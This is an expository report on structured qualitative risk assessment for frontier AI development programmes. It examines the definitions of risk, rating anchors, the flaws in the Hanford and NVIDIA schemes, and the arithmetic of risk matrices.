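# Structured qualitative risk assessment for frontier AI development programmes

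## What is being rated, and for what decision

A structured qualitative risk assessment follows a written procedure to grade risks in ordered categories, such as low, medium and high, rather than calculating the probability of a loss. American engineering agencies have worked this way for decades. The US Department of Energy, in *Risk Analysis and Management* (1996), told its project managers to grade every risk they identified as low, medium or high. Companies that build advanced AI, and the officials who oversee them, now use related schemes.

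A frontier AI programme is the whole effort to build one of the most capable AI models, from research and computing through training and testing to internal use and release. The people running it must decide whether to start a very expensive training run, or whether to release a finished model to the public. They seldom have a long record of comparable cases from which to estimate the odds, so they usually grade the risks instead, and those grades help only if the reader knows what they refer to.

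### Risk, and three ways to assess it

Engineering guides commonly define a risk by how likely an unwanted event is and how bad its consequences would be. The US Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) uses that pair and keeps the word "risk" for events that may still not happen. It calls an event that has happened, or is certain to, an "issue", which the programme manages separately. *NASA Risk Management Handbook* (Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues, 2024) starts from the programme's aims, using the agency's definition of risk as "the potential for shortfalls with respect to achieving explicitly established and stated objectives". It then breaks risk down into scenarios, each with a likelihood and a consequence.

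People often rate a risk without specifying the scenario. "Network risk" in a data centre could mean a late delivery or a fault under full load, so two people rating it may have different events in mind. One remedy, from the Department of Defense, is to write the risk as an "if–then" sentence. For an AI programme, this might be "If the network between the chips fails at full scale, then training will finish two months late."

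Assessments of that sentence can take three forms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines them in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) and repeats the definitions in a short glossary, *Measurements for Information Security* (2020).

A qualitative assessment uses categories without numbers. For example, an assessor might rate the chance of a late finish as "high" because nobody has run a network of this size.

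A semi-quantitative assessment uses bins or representative numbers whose meaning does not carry over to other settings. On the Department of Defense's five-level scale, a likelihood of 3 means a probability above 40 and up to 60 per cent. A 3 does not have that meaning on a ten-level scale, and it is not three times a 1. The levels only show order, so the department warns against scores such as 2.4.

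A quantitative assessment uses numbers whose meaning and proportions stay the same in any context. For example, someone else can use "a 35 per cent chance of finishing more than thirty days late" directly in their own budget. Safety engineers in mature industries set limits in this form. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

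Dezfuli and colleagues consider it a misconception that soft evidence calls for words and hard evidence for numbers. They argue that numbers provide objectivity rather than precision, since a wide range can express soft evidence, while the meaning of a bare "high" depends on the speaker. In their example, the same cost looks high to someone on a low-budget project and insignificant to someone who watches the whole agency. They grant that qualitative work is cheaper, quicker to set up and easier to explain, but warn that sorting risks into rough bins may not separate the options well enough when tens or hundreds of millions of dollars depend on the choice. A frontier training run can cost that much. A qualitative scheme can meet part of their objection by putting bounds into its written descriptions ("more than thirty days late") while keeping the grade itself a word.

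### Two families of scheme

In a guideline-based rating, the assessor compares each risk factor, a feature of the programme that seems to drive risk, with written descriptions of each level, called anchors. Using a crude set of anchors for novelty, the assessor might rate it low if the team has used this training method at this scale before, medium if it has used the method only on smaller models, and high if nobody has shown that the method works. The 1996 Department of Energy guide has similar screening questions on new technology, interfaces and the number of key participants.

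A risk matrix is used to rate an event. The assessor picks a level for the event's likelihood and a level for its consequence, then looks up the grade for that pair in a table. The network failure above might get a 3 for likelihood and a 4 for consequence, a combination that might be graded "high".

Guideline-based ratings and matrices require different knowledge. A guideline-based rating rests mostly on facts about the present, such as whether the team has used a method before, which anyone with access to the engineers can find out. But it doesn't estimate the size of the loss, and the link from factor to loss is an assumption made by whoever wrote the guideline. With a matrix, the assessor has to estimate both the chance and the size of the loss. Both estimates are guesses, which the guideline doesn't require, and the table that combines them also has faults.

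### Three kinds of risk, by who bears the loss

Technical risk is the chance that the system will not work as its builders intended, and the consequences for the programme if it doesn't. Schedule risk is the chance and size of delay against the planned dates. Both kinds of loss fall first on the programme, its funders and waiting customers. Safety risk is the chance and severity of harm to people or society, including many people who have no role or say in the programme.

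The standards differ in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the general international standard for risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with the guide for safety standards, which defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. An organisation can satisfy the first definition by considering only effects on its own objectives. The Department of Defense measures consequences as deviations from the programme's own baselines for cost, schedule and performance, so an injury to an outsider would count only if it affected one of these.

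Likelihood scales built for programmes are poorly suited to safety too. The lowest band on the Department of Defense's scale runs from 1 to 20 per cent. Ziosi and colleagues report that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. The units differ, so the comparison is loose, but both nuclear thresholds are far below the 1 per cent at which the defence scale starts.

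Lowering one kind of risk can raise another. Suppose that, a week before a planned release, testers find they can persuade a model to bypass its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The developer delays the release by two months to test further and fix the problems it finds. If the fixes work, the safety risk of the release falls. But schedule risk rises, because the programme is now more likely to miss later deadlines, such as those for a customer contract or a training run that needs the same chips. The company may also keep using the model internally during those two months, in which case the delay does not reduce the safety risk of internal use and may prolong it.

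Engineers regard such trade-offs as ordinary. ISO's standard *Space systems — Programme management — Risk management* (2025) describes risk as "tradable" against a project's resources, including schedule and safety. In AI, however, the developer bears the burden of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to people outside the organisation. A single overall grade would hide that transfer, which is a good reason to keep the three kinds separate.

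### The stages of a programme and their decisions

A rating is worth making when at least one possible grade would change what someone does next. The table lists the stages of a typical frontier AI programme and the decision its managers face at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Decision that needs a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Leaders choose a research direction, a budget and target dates | Whether to commit to the plan, and how much spare time and money to hold |
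| Computing | The developer buys or rents chips, power and data-centre space | Which suppliers to depend on, and whether to pay for an alternative |
| Training | Engineers train the model on very large amounts of data, then shape its behaviour with further training | Whether to start the run, continue it or stop it |
| Testing | Staff and outside evaluators measure the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and attack its safeguards | Whether the evidence is good enough to go on |
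| Internal use | Staff and automated systems use the model inside the company, often for programming and research | What access to give the model, and how closely to watch it |
| Release | Customers or the public gain access, at once or in steps | Whether to release, delay, restrict or add safeguards |

The stages of development overlap. Developers test models during training and may start using them internally long before testing ends. An assessor who waits for the release decision to rate safety risk therefore misses some of the exposure, because a model with access to the company's own systems can do damage there before release.

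Technical and schedule ratings matter most in the first two stages, when the developer can still easily change the plan. In later stages, most developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such a threshold is a proxy that captures whether a harm is possible but often neglects the circumstances that make it likely, such as who is trying to misuse these systems. They also doubt that cost-benefit analysis can settle the release decision, because it works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can price the harms.

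### What the assessor writes down first

Five choices made before grading determine what a grade means: the unit being rated, the period covered, whose losses count, which outcome the grade describes, and whether the grade accounts for safeguards.

The unit being rated may be the whole programme, one model or one task, and the choice can change the rating. In an invented example, an overrun of $50 million is 12.5 per cent of a training run's $400 million budget but only 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion programme. On the Department of Defense's sample cost scale, an overrun of 10 per cent or more is rated 5, the top level, and one below 1 per cent is rated 2. The boundary of the unit is harder to draw in AI than in most engineering. Ziosi and colleagues note that the same firm may both develop a model and sell services built on it, that other firms adapt and reuse the model, and that there is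 no standard way to list who depends on whom.

The period matters just as much, because two assessors can correctly give very different ratings to the same risk if they rate it over different periods. Suppose both accept that there is a 5 per cent chance in any month of a hardware failure that halts work for a fortnight, and that the months are independent. One rates the three-month training run, where the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, which is "Not Likely" (level 1) on the defence scale. The other rates the two-year programme, where the chance is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent, which is "Highly Likely" (level 4). The Department of Energy's rule is that managers rate the whole project unless the chance varies between phases, in which case they rate the current or next phase.

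A risk's grade can move from one end of the scale to the other depending on whose losses the assessor counts. If a released model gives criminals useful help for a week before the developer repairs it, the programme may lose a few days of engineers' time, while the criminals' victims may lose much more. An assessor who counts only cost and schedule will in good faith rate this risk low. Deliberate misuse is also hard to rate because its likelihood depends on what hostile people decide to do, which changes with politics and opportunity. For such cases, Dezfuli and colleagues advise the assessor to assume that any credible attempt will take place and to rate the chance that it succeeds. An assessor who also factors in how rare attackers are will reach a lower figure from the same test results.

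A rating also depends on which outcome is being rated. Suppose a fault would cost one week in nine cases out of ten and thirty weeks in the tenth. The expected delay is 3.9 weeks, and the worst credible delay is thirty. On the Department of Defense's sample schedule scale, a delay of more than six months in getting a system to its users rates 4, while a slip that leaves all the key dates unchanged rates 2. The department tells assessors to rate the greatest anticipated impact, as if the risk were fully realised. Dezfuli and colleagues are warier of dramatic cases, and want assessors to describe each possible outcome by how far it falls short of the objectives, rather than label the whole scenario by an event such as an explosion or a cancelled budget. For safety risk, the worst credible outcome seems the better default, because an average over many harmless cases can hide a disaster. The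 rating then depends heavily on what counts as "credible", so the assessor should state what that word excludes.

Finally, a rating depends on which safeguards it takes into account. Safety engineers distinguish inherent risk, before any mitigation, from residual risk, which remains after it. A model that could help an expert build a weapon might have "high" inherent risk and "low" residual risk, and the difference between the two ratings is a claim about how well the safeguards work. The Department of Defense uses a measure between the two, which takes existing conditions as given and ignores further mitigation that the programme has only planned. Many AI developers instead rate marginal risk, which is the difference from some baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the baselines vary from firm to firm and include human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous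 model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves and each model adds a little risk to the one before, five models in a row can be rated "low" while the total risk rises.

### Three kinds of risk by three sources

Kinds of risk describe losses without identifying their causes, and a cause of one sort often leads to a loss of another. Dezfuli and colleagues, for example, mention risks that have technical causes but appear as cost and delay. Labels can mislead because some of them name the cause instead. The Department of Defense uses "technical" this way, and counts integration problems, where parts of a system or separate systems have to work together, as technical risks. Classifying risks separately by loss and by cause avoids this confusion.

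Three sources of risk deserve particular attention in a frontier AI programme. Novelty is how far the technology, or its use, goes beyond what anyone has shown to work. An interface is a point where two systems, teams or organisations depend on each other. A key participant is an organisation or group whose failure or conduct could change the outcome, such as the only supplier of a chip. Combining these three sources with the three kinds of risk gives nine cells, each with its own question.

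| Source | Technical risk | Schedule risk | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Will a method that worked on small models work on a large one? | How late could a task run that nobody has done before? | Could the model have a dangerous ability that the tests miss? |
| Interfaces | Do chips, network and training software work together at full scale? | Which teams must stop if one hands over late? | Do the safeguards hold when a customer connects the model to other tools? |
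| Key participants | Can the supplier deliver what the design needs? | Does the release wait on a single outside evaluator? | Will every partner with access keep the model secure? |

An event can spread from one cell to another. A late delivery of chips belongs in the cell for key participants and schedule, but if the developer makes up the lost weeks by cutting tests short, it partly becomes a safety risk.

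## Writing the rating guidelines

Raters can grade a question such as "Do chips, network and training software work together at full scale?" only after someone has decided which answers count as low, medium and high. Anchors record that decision. Small wording mistakes in anchors can change a grade, and a set of anchors from the clean-up of American nuclear sites contains several such mistakes.

### Screening questions and anchors

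Under the Department of Energy's 1996 guide, a project team starts with yes-or-no questions. The sample list has sixteen headings and a seventeenth for anything else. The technology questions cover new or poorly understood technology, existing technology in a new application, and modernised technology in an old one. The time questions cover constraints that could move the finish date and parts that take long to obtain. The interface questions cover effects on transport and infrastructure, links between projects, and links with a facility already operating. The safety questions cover hazardous materials, contamination, newly recognised kinds of accident and accidental nuclear chain reactions. The only question about key participants is whether more than one primary contractor will do the work.

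A "yes" normally means that the team should evaluate the matter further and record the assumptions, defaults and uncertainties behind its judgement. It is not a rating in itself, and for four of the sample questions it is the reassuring answer. These include whether adequate resources are available and whether anyone has characterised the waste on the site. There is no question under political visibility. A team will notice these slips if it discusses each answer, but may miss them if it only counts the yeses.

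The guide offers a formula, a chart and the team's own judgement as ways to turn an answer into a grade. Staff at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, used a table of anchors instead. The contractor B&W Hanford Company included the table in a 1999 plan for clearing and dismantling the site's Plutonium Finishing Plant, a 10- to 20-year job estimated to cost $1.35 billion. The Department of Energy (1999) sent the plan, the *Integrated Project Management Plan for the Plutonium Finishing Plant Stabilization and Deactivation Project*, to the federal board that oversees safety at such sites.

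The company called its table a "Risk Assessment Matrix", although the table has no scales for likelihood or consequence. It lists thirteen factors, with anchors for three levels. Five of the factors appear here in condensed form.

| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Off the shelf; extensive previous use; little or no testing needed | Proven state of the art; some previous use; some testing needed | New or unproven; little or no previous use; extensive testing of the basic principle needed; complex or highly engineered |
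| Interfaces | Little or no impact from other site programmes, operations or contractors; mature interfaces already in use | Potential impact from these; some new interfaces to set up and manage | Potential major impact; multiple or complex interfaces, perhaps with competing objectives |
| Safety | Fewer than 50 full-time staff; little or no construction; experienced contractor; mature worker-safety programme; exemplary safety record | 50 to 150 staff; most of a worker-safety programme in place; excellent record; existing hazards well understood | More than 150 staff; significant construction; some hazards poorly understood; no strong record or mature programme |
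| Time | No known constraints; simple and clear order of tasks; resources committed | Some constraints, which won't affect the finish date; validated assumptions; some outside resources, very likely available | Multiple constraints or a compressed schedule; tasks planned only in concept; resources uncommitted or not identified |
| Key participants | 1 | 2–3 | 3 or more |

The Department of Energy's later advice, the *Risk Management Guide* (2011), follows a different method. The guide is voluntary and was last changed in 2021. EFCOG's training slides on it, *DOE G 413 3-7A Risk Management*, describe assessing risks by probability and consequence.

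At Hanford, the team was to record its grades on a data sheet headed with the area under assessment, such as cost or schedule. Beside each factor, it would enter the grade, the contributors to the risk, and any mitigation and contingency plans. An AI team might fill in the technology line as "High; nobody has trained a model this large with this method; run it at half scale first and keep the old method ready."

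The anchors, however, are the same for every area. Unproven technology is rated "high" on both the cost and schedule sheets, even if it threatens only the schedule, so a team that wants different grades must depart from the anchors. The sheet also has no column for the evidence behind a grade, its date or the assessors' doubts.

B&W Hanford had not completed a formal assessment when it issued the plan, and the sheet in the plan is blank, so the plan provides no evidence of how well the table worked. Applying the table to facts from the same package of documents shows how much room for interpretation it leaves. In its covering letter, the Department of Energy said that the plant would treat its plutonium solutions by a precipitation process that another plutonium site, Rocky Flats, had used successfully. An assessor who gives full credit for that experience might rate the technology low, and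 one who gives partial credit would choose medium. An assessor who counts only experience at Hanford would find "little or no previous facility or site application", which is an anchor for a high rating.

The interface row is similarly ambiguous, because "other site programs" could mean programmes at other sites or other programmes at Hanford. The company had assumed that a storage building at the Savannah River site, in South Carolina, would open three years late, and had chosen temporary cans for the plutonium on that basis. By July, three months after the company delivered the plan, the department could see that the delay might last much longer and had decided to change the packaging. On the second reading, the anchor does not cover the storage building.

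### What the safety row leaves out

B&W Hanford defined project risk as risk to the technical, cost or schedule baseline, and warned that it "should not be confused with health and safety risks". The company considered health and safety only so far as they affected a baseline. A long halt to work delays a project even if nobody gets hurt. The company had halted plutonium work at the plant for an extended period to correct deficiencies in performance, and had restarted it in January 1999.

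The safety row fits this narrow purpose. Its anchors describe the size of the workforce, the amount of construction, and the contractor's record and safety programme, but not how many people an accident could harm or how badly. A team of forty with an exemplary record could get a low grade while handling material that is dangerous to people far beyond the site. In this report's terms, the row mostly measures schedule and cost risk, so a frontier AI developer that copied it could not use a low grade as evidence that a model was safe to release.

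### Where the anchors fail

A project with three key participants fits both the medium and the high anchor. This is probably a slip, because the row for the number of sites has the levels 1, 2–3, and 4 or more, which don't overlap. Under the 1996 guide, a high risk needs its own management plan, while ordinary good practice is enough for most medium risks. Whether the project gets a plan could therefore depend on which column the assessor reads first.

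The plan's funding row grades duration as less than one year, two to three years, or three or more years. An eighteen-month project fits none of these levels, and a project of exactly three years fits two. The time row also has a gap. "Medium" covers constraints that will not affect the completion date, and "high" covers multiple constraints or a compressed schedule, so a single constraint that is certain to delay completion fits neither. The description of "high" also mentions "invalidated assumptions", which literally means assumptions that have proved false, but the company probably meant assumptions that nobody had checked yet.

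In the safety row, the contractor's record is "exemplary" at the low level and "excellent" at the medium level, while at the high level the contractor lacks a strong record. A merely good record doesn't clearly fit any level, and the plan gives no injury rate or other fact to distinguish exemplary from excellent.

Most rows also combine several conditions without stating whether all must hold. In the technology row, three conditions appear at every level: the type of technology, its previous use and the testing it needs. Each can be low, medium or high, which gives 3³ = 27 combinations, only three of which fall entirely in one column. If every condition must hold, the other 24 combinations have no grade. If the worst condition sets the grade, 19 of the 27 are high, seven are medium and one is low. If at least two conditions must agree, each grade gets seven combinations and the other six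 have no grade. The combinations aren't equally likely in real projects, but an assessor still needs to know which rule applies.

### NVIDIA's five model-risk levels

The chip designer NVIDIA uses guidelines to rate its own AI models. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme, applicable from August 2025, that assigns each model one of five levels, MR1 to MR5. According to the paper, NVIDIA was not developing frontier models, so it wrote the rules for such models in advance.

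| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defence and security | (blank) |
| Capabilities | Object detection, clustering, recommendation, translation | Image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning, text generation | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Biometric identification, or a wide variety of distinct capabilities | A wide variety of undefined capabilities |
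| Autonomy | Only returns outputs on request | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent without user approval |
| What the level triggers | Engineers document test results | Same as MR1 | Engineers also document mitigation, with periodic review | Detailed assessment and approval by a business-unit leader | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

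A model's level is the highest of its three scores, so assessors know which level to assign when the conditions disagree, which the Hanford table doesn't specify. The drawback is that a single high score can put a fairly simple system at the top level. Simkin and colleagues mention a system that monitors who enters a shop, and observe that it becomes riskier if it acts on its own. By use and capability it is MR1, but if it could act without anyone's approval it would be MR5 and would go to the same committee as a frontier model.

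The capability anchors are weakest for general-purpose language models, where they matter most for frontier AI. Such a model has many abilities that testers can list, and probably others that nobody has thought to test. One assessor could therefore call its capabilities "distinct" and another "undefined", and that choice decides whether a manager or an independent committee must approve the model. In the autonomy row, the levels overlap because the middle ones depend on whether an agent behaves predictably and the upper ones on whether a person supervises it. A supervised agent with unpredictable behaviour fits both MR3 and MR4, and the highest-score rule determines which applies.

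That rule is less useful when information is missing. A model with "no intended industry" gets the lowest score for use, which treats an unknown use as harmless. For a frontier model, the capability score makes up for this. But a speech-synthesis model with no declared use, available only on request, would be rated MR2, even though a fraudster could use it to imitate someone's voice.

Simkin and colleagues also give two accounts of whether a level can fall. They first write that ordinary mitigation should not lower it, so the module that detects obstacles for a self-driving vehicle remains MR3 even if its perception is perfect. Later, they acknowledge the contrast but allow a drop from MR5 to MR4 if the company tests a model under well-defined conditions and then uses technical controls to confine it to those conditions. This exception is defensible because a model that can do only one job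 is in effect a different product. But they also list restricting a model's use as a mitigation, so a team could describe the same restriction as either a mitigation or a change to the product. A written guideline needs to state whether its grades describe inherent or residual risk, and what counts as a change to the product itself.

They concede that such simple categories have "known challenges around reliability", but consider them a better proxy for risk than the amount of computing used in training. In the detailed assessment, individual hazards get a separate score from 1 to 64.

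### Five tests for an anchor

The faults in the two schemes suggest five tests that the author of a guideline can apply before anyone uses it.

| Test | How to check | Example of a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Levels do not overlap | Try every boundary value; each should fit one level only | "Under 12 months", "12 to under 36 months", "36 months or more" |
| There are no gaps | Try values and cases that fall between the descriptions | Add a level for one constraint that delays the finish |
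| The evidence is observable | Give two people the same documents and compare their grades | Replace "excellent record" with a limit on injuries over the past two years |
| Each anchor has one condition | Look for lists, slashes and "and" | Split the row, or state that the worst condition decides |
| There is a rule for "unknown" | Try to grade a case with the key fact missing | Record "unknown" and treat it as high until a named person finds out |

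The rule that unknowns are rated "high" is the most debatable. In a very new programme, assessors may lack so many facts that most rows come out high, and managers may then stop paying attention to the grades. Rating unknowns as "low" is worse, because a team could improve its grades by not investigating. Recording "unknown" as a separate entry, with the same consequences as "high", avoids part of the problem, because managers can then see which grades they might lower by running a test and which would need a change of plan.

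An anchor can pass all five tests and still measure the wrong thing. The number of staff on a project is easy to observe, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the project could do, so a headcount anchor would fail even with flawless boundaries. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". Both properties matter, but a quantitative anchor can still fail because of its boundary, as "3 or more" did at Hanford.

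### One row rewritten for an AI programme

The row for key participants is short enough to fix completely. Changing "3 or more" to "4 or more" removes the overlap but doesn't define who counts as "key". The version below covers only organisations outside the developer. The Hanford row also counts the developer's own teams, but here the row on interfaces covers them.

The assessor counts each outside organisation that the programme's plan relies on for training, testing or release. The assessor leaves out an organisation if the developer already has a contract under which another would take over its work.

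| Level | Outside organisations without a contracted substitute |
|---|---|
| Low | None |
| Medium | One or two |
| High | Three or more |
| Unknown | Nobody has checked the current plan against the contracts; treat as high until someone has |

Suppose a developer depends on one chip supplier, one outside evaluator and two cloud companies that have agreed to take over each other's work if necessary. Four participants count as "high" on the Hanford table. On the new row, the cloud companies aren't counted because each can replace the other, which leaves two participants, or "medium". The assessor names the chip supplier and the evaluator on the data sheet. A standby contract with a second evaluator would reduce the count to one, which anyone with access to the contracts could verify, but the grade would still be "medium".

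The cut-offs are still a matter of judgement, so the developer should test them on past programmes before relying on them. The row also gives every organisation the same weight, and a contract doesn't prove that the substitute could do the work.

### Why write guidelines at all

The Department of Energy's 1996 guide allows a team to grade risks purely on experience and judgement, and suggests that this suits cheaper and less complex projects. On a larger project, people who did not take part in the grading will need to know why a risk got its grade.

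Suppose one assessor at Hanford rates the precipitation process low and another rates it medium. With anchors, they soon find that they disagree about how much experience at Rocky Flats should count, when they could otherwise argue for an hour about how risky the process feels. The project manager can settle that point and add the answer to the guideline so the next team doesn't have to argue about it.

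Outside reviewers benefit in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the published safety policies of twelve frontier developers against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from standards in AI and industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A developer that thinks its rating is unfair can point to the criterion or weight it disputes.

Written levels also encourage people to arrange projects so that they just qualify for a lower risk grade. A team can split a project with 52 staff into two with 26 each, and both then meet the headcount anchor for low safety risk although the work is the same. The 1996 guide warns that formulas do not replace the project team's professional judgement, and neither do anchors. Assessors should be free to override an anchor if they write their reason beside the grade, so that whoever revises the guideline can see which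 anchors don't work in practice.

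## Building a risk matrix, and where its arithmetic misleads

A risk matrix needs anchors just as a guideline does, one set for likelihood and another for consequence. It also needs a rule that combines the two levels into one grade. A bad rule can rank a small risk above a large one even if the anchors are clear and the assessors are careful.

### From bands to actions

Take a matrix for accidents at an AI developer's data centres over one year. It counts only the developer's own financial loss.

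The first step in building a risk matrix is to divide likelihood into bands. Equal bands, such as the five on the Department of Defense's scale, work well for events with a fair chance of happening, such as a late delivery, but not for rare events, because a 2 per cent chance and a 19 per cent chance get the same level. Logarithmic bands rise by a constant factor. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 equal levels, while a logarithmic scale would need only four.

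The British government grades national emergencies this way. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments estimate the likelihood of a reasonable worst case as a percentage and convert it to a score from 1 to 5. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the likelihood of a pandemic at 5 to 25 per cent, which is level 4. The top of that band is five times the bottom, and if the lower bands follow the same pattern, level 2 starts at 0.2 per cent.

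The British scheme puts the percentage before the score, which is worth copying because it lets readers check the conversion. But its estimates cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and only two for malicious acts, so the same score can mean different yearly chances. The words attached to the bands don't help either, because the government's guide labels 5 to 25 per cent "High", while Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the same band as "highly unlikely".

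Accidents at a data centre range from a failed cooling pump to a fire that destroys the building, so tenfold bands suit them better than fivefold ones.

Consequence bands raise the same choice, as well as the choice of where the top band should end. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of research by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel on the oil and gas industry, gives an example in which the top band covers every loss above $20 million. A $20 million loss then gets the same level as a $50 billion loss, the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. Open-ended frequency bands cause a similar problem. Krisper compares a leak that spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour with one that spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency level, and the weekly leak gets the higher grade, although the smaller spills add up to 52.5 pounds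 a week. The data-centre matrix therefore stops at $1 billion, and anything that could cost more goes to a separate study.

Next comes the rule for combining the levels. In this matrix the assessor adds them, and the total sets the colour.

| Likelihood in one year | 1: under $100,000 | 2: $100,000 to under $1m | 3: $1m to under $10m | 4: $10m to under $100m | 5: $100m to under $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
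| 5: 10% or more | 6 green | 7 yellow | 8 yellow | 9 red | 10 red |
| 4: 1% to under 10% | 5 green | 6 green | 7 yellow | 8 yellow | 9 red |
| 3: 0.1% to under 1% | 4 green | 5 green | 6 green | 7 yellow | 8 yellow |
| 2: 0.01% to under 0.1% | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green | 6 green | 7 yellow |
| 1: under 0.01% | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green | 6 green |

Each colour then needs an action. In the oil industry, according to JPT, green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable without mitigation. At the data centres, green might mean that staff keep the present controls, yellow that a named engineer watches the risk and proposes a cheaper way to reduce it, and red that the site manager halts the work until someone has reduced the risk. Only the cells should be coloured. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*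 (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) warns against colouring the likelihood and severity levels too, because whether a severe event is a high risk also depends on how likely it is.

The person who will act on the colours should choose them. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that likelihood and outcome leave out how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each loss. A 5 per cent chance of losing $200 million and a 50 per cent chance of losing $20 million both score 9 in the table, and both have an expected loss (probability multiplied by loss) of $10 million. A company that could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one has good reason to treat them differently.

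One remedy is to give consequence more weight. In a US Army matrix that Wall reproduces, likelihood runs from 1 to 5 with a weight of 0.4, and consequence runs from 1 to 4 with a weight of 0.6. Wall describes the score as a product, but the printed numbers fit a weighted sum. An almost certain, negligible event scores 2.6, which is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1, whereas multiplying the weighted levels would give 1.2. Anyone who inherits a matrix can check a few cells this way before trusting the stated rule.

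### A formula that makes trifles high

To use the formula in the Department of Energy's 1996 guide, a project team estimates the probability P on a scale from 0 to 1. It then takes the consequence C from a table whose sample values run from 0.1, for minimal or no effect on cost and schedule, to 0.9, for goals that the project cannot achieve. The risk factor is

RF = P + C − (P × C).

A risk is high if RF is above 0.7 and low if it is below 0.3. The formula can be rearranged as RF = 1 − (1 − P)(1 − C), which would be the chance that at least one of two independent events happens if P and C were the chances of those events. But C is the size of a loss. A risk matters only if it has both a significant chance of happening and a significant loss if it does, whereas this formula gives a high score when either P or C is large.

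The sample consequence table leads to these grades:

| Consequence | Low if P is | Medium if P is | High if P is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1: minimal or none | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| 0.3: small reduction in results | never | up to 0.57 | above 0.57 |
| 0.5: some reduction | never | up to 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| 0.7: significant degradation | never | never | anything above 0 |
| 0.9: goals out of reach | never | never | anything above 0 |

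An unimportant event is rated high risk once its probability exceeds two-thirds. A significant event is rated high risk even at a probability of one in a million, so the team's probability estimate does not affect the rating for the two worst severity levels.

The Department of Energy knew that the formula graded many risks as high, and called it the most conservative of its three methods. Caution might justify grading more risks as high, but it doesn't justify ranking them in the wrong order. On a finer consequence scale, an event with P = 0.72 and C = 0.02 has a risk factor of 0.73, which is high. An event with P = 0.40 and C = 0.45 has a risk factor of 0.67, which is medium, even though its P × C is 12.5 times larger (0.18 against 0.0144). The first event therefore gets its own management plan, and the second may not. The department lets a team accept a high risk of low consequence if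 it records why, but the team is then using its own judgement to correct the formula.

Replacing the formula with P × C would fix that example but not the problem with the consequence scale. Under the guide, the team assigns its own dollar figure to each value of C. If the team assigns $50,000 to 0.1 and $50 million to 0.9, then for two risks with the same P, the losses can differ by a factor of 1,000 while the scores differ by a factor of only 9.

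### Multiplying ranks

Most matrices use whole-number levels, and many organisations multiply the likelihood level by the severity level. One example, from an article published by Wolters Kluwer, is a matrix in the British aviation regulator's guidance on safety management. A remote, hazardous event scores twice as high on it as an improbable, major one, but the levels don't justify concluding that the first is twice as risky.

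Multiplying the levels can also rank events in the wrong order. In the data-centre matrix, an event at likelihood 3 and consequence 2 would score 6, and an event at likelihood 1 and consequence 5 would score 5. At typical values from the middle of the bands, the first event has a 0.3 per cent chance of causing a $300,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $900. The second has a 0.003 per cent chance of causing a $300 million loss, which is an expected loss of $9,000, ten times larger. Adding the levels gives scores of 5 and 6, which ranks the two events correctly.

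Addition works here because each step up on either axis multiplies the expected loss by about ten, so adding levels has the same effect as multiplying likelihood by consequence. This holds only if the steps on both axes are equal. With fivefold likelihood bands and tenfold consequence bands, likelihood 5 with consequence 1 and likelihood 1 with consequence 5 both total 6. But four steps of likelihood multiply the expected loss by 5⁴ = 625, while four steps of consequence multiply it by 10,000, so the rare, severe event has 16 times the expected loss. Counting each likelihood step as 0.7 of a consequence step corrects this.

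Krisper objects to all such arithmetic because an ordinal scale supports only "more" and "less". He is right about levels that consist of words like "unlikely" and "serious". But when the bands have numerical limits that rise by a constant factor, the levels give more information than order alone, and adding them is a fair approximation. Carmakers already do this under ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. Their engineers add three logarithmic ranks, for severity, exposure and controllability. A total of up to 6 puts a hazard in the lowest class, and totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 put it in four increasingly strict ones. Krisper reports that a drop from the strictest class to the next can halve the work of developing a product, so an error of one rank is expensive.

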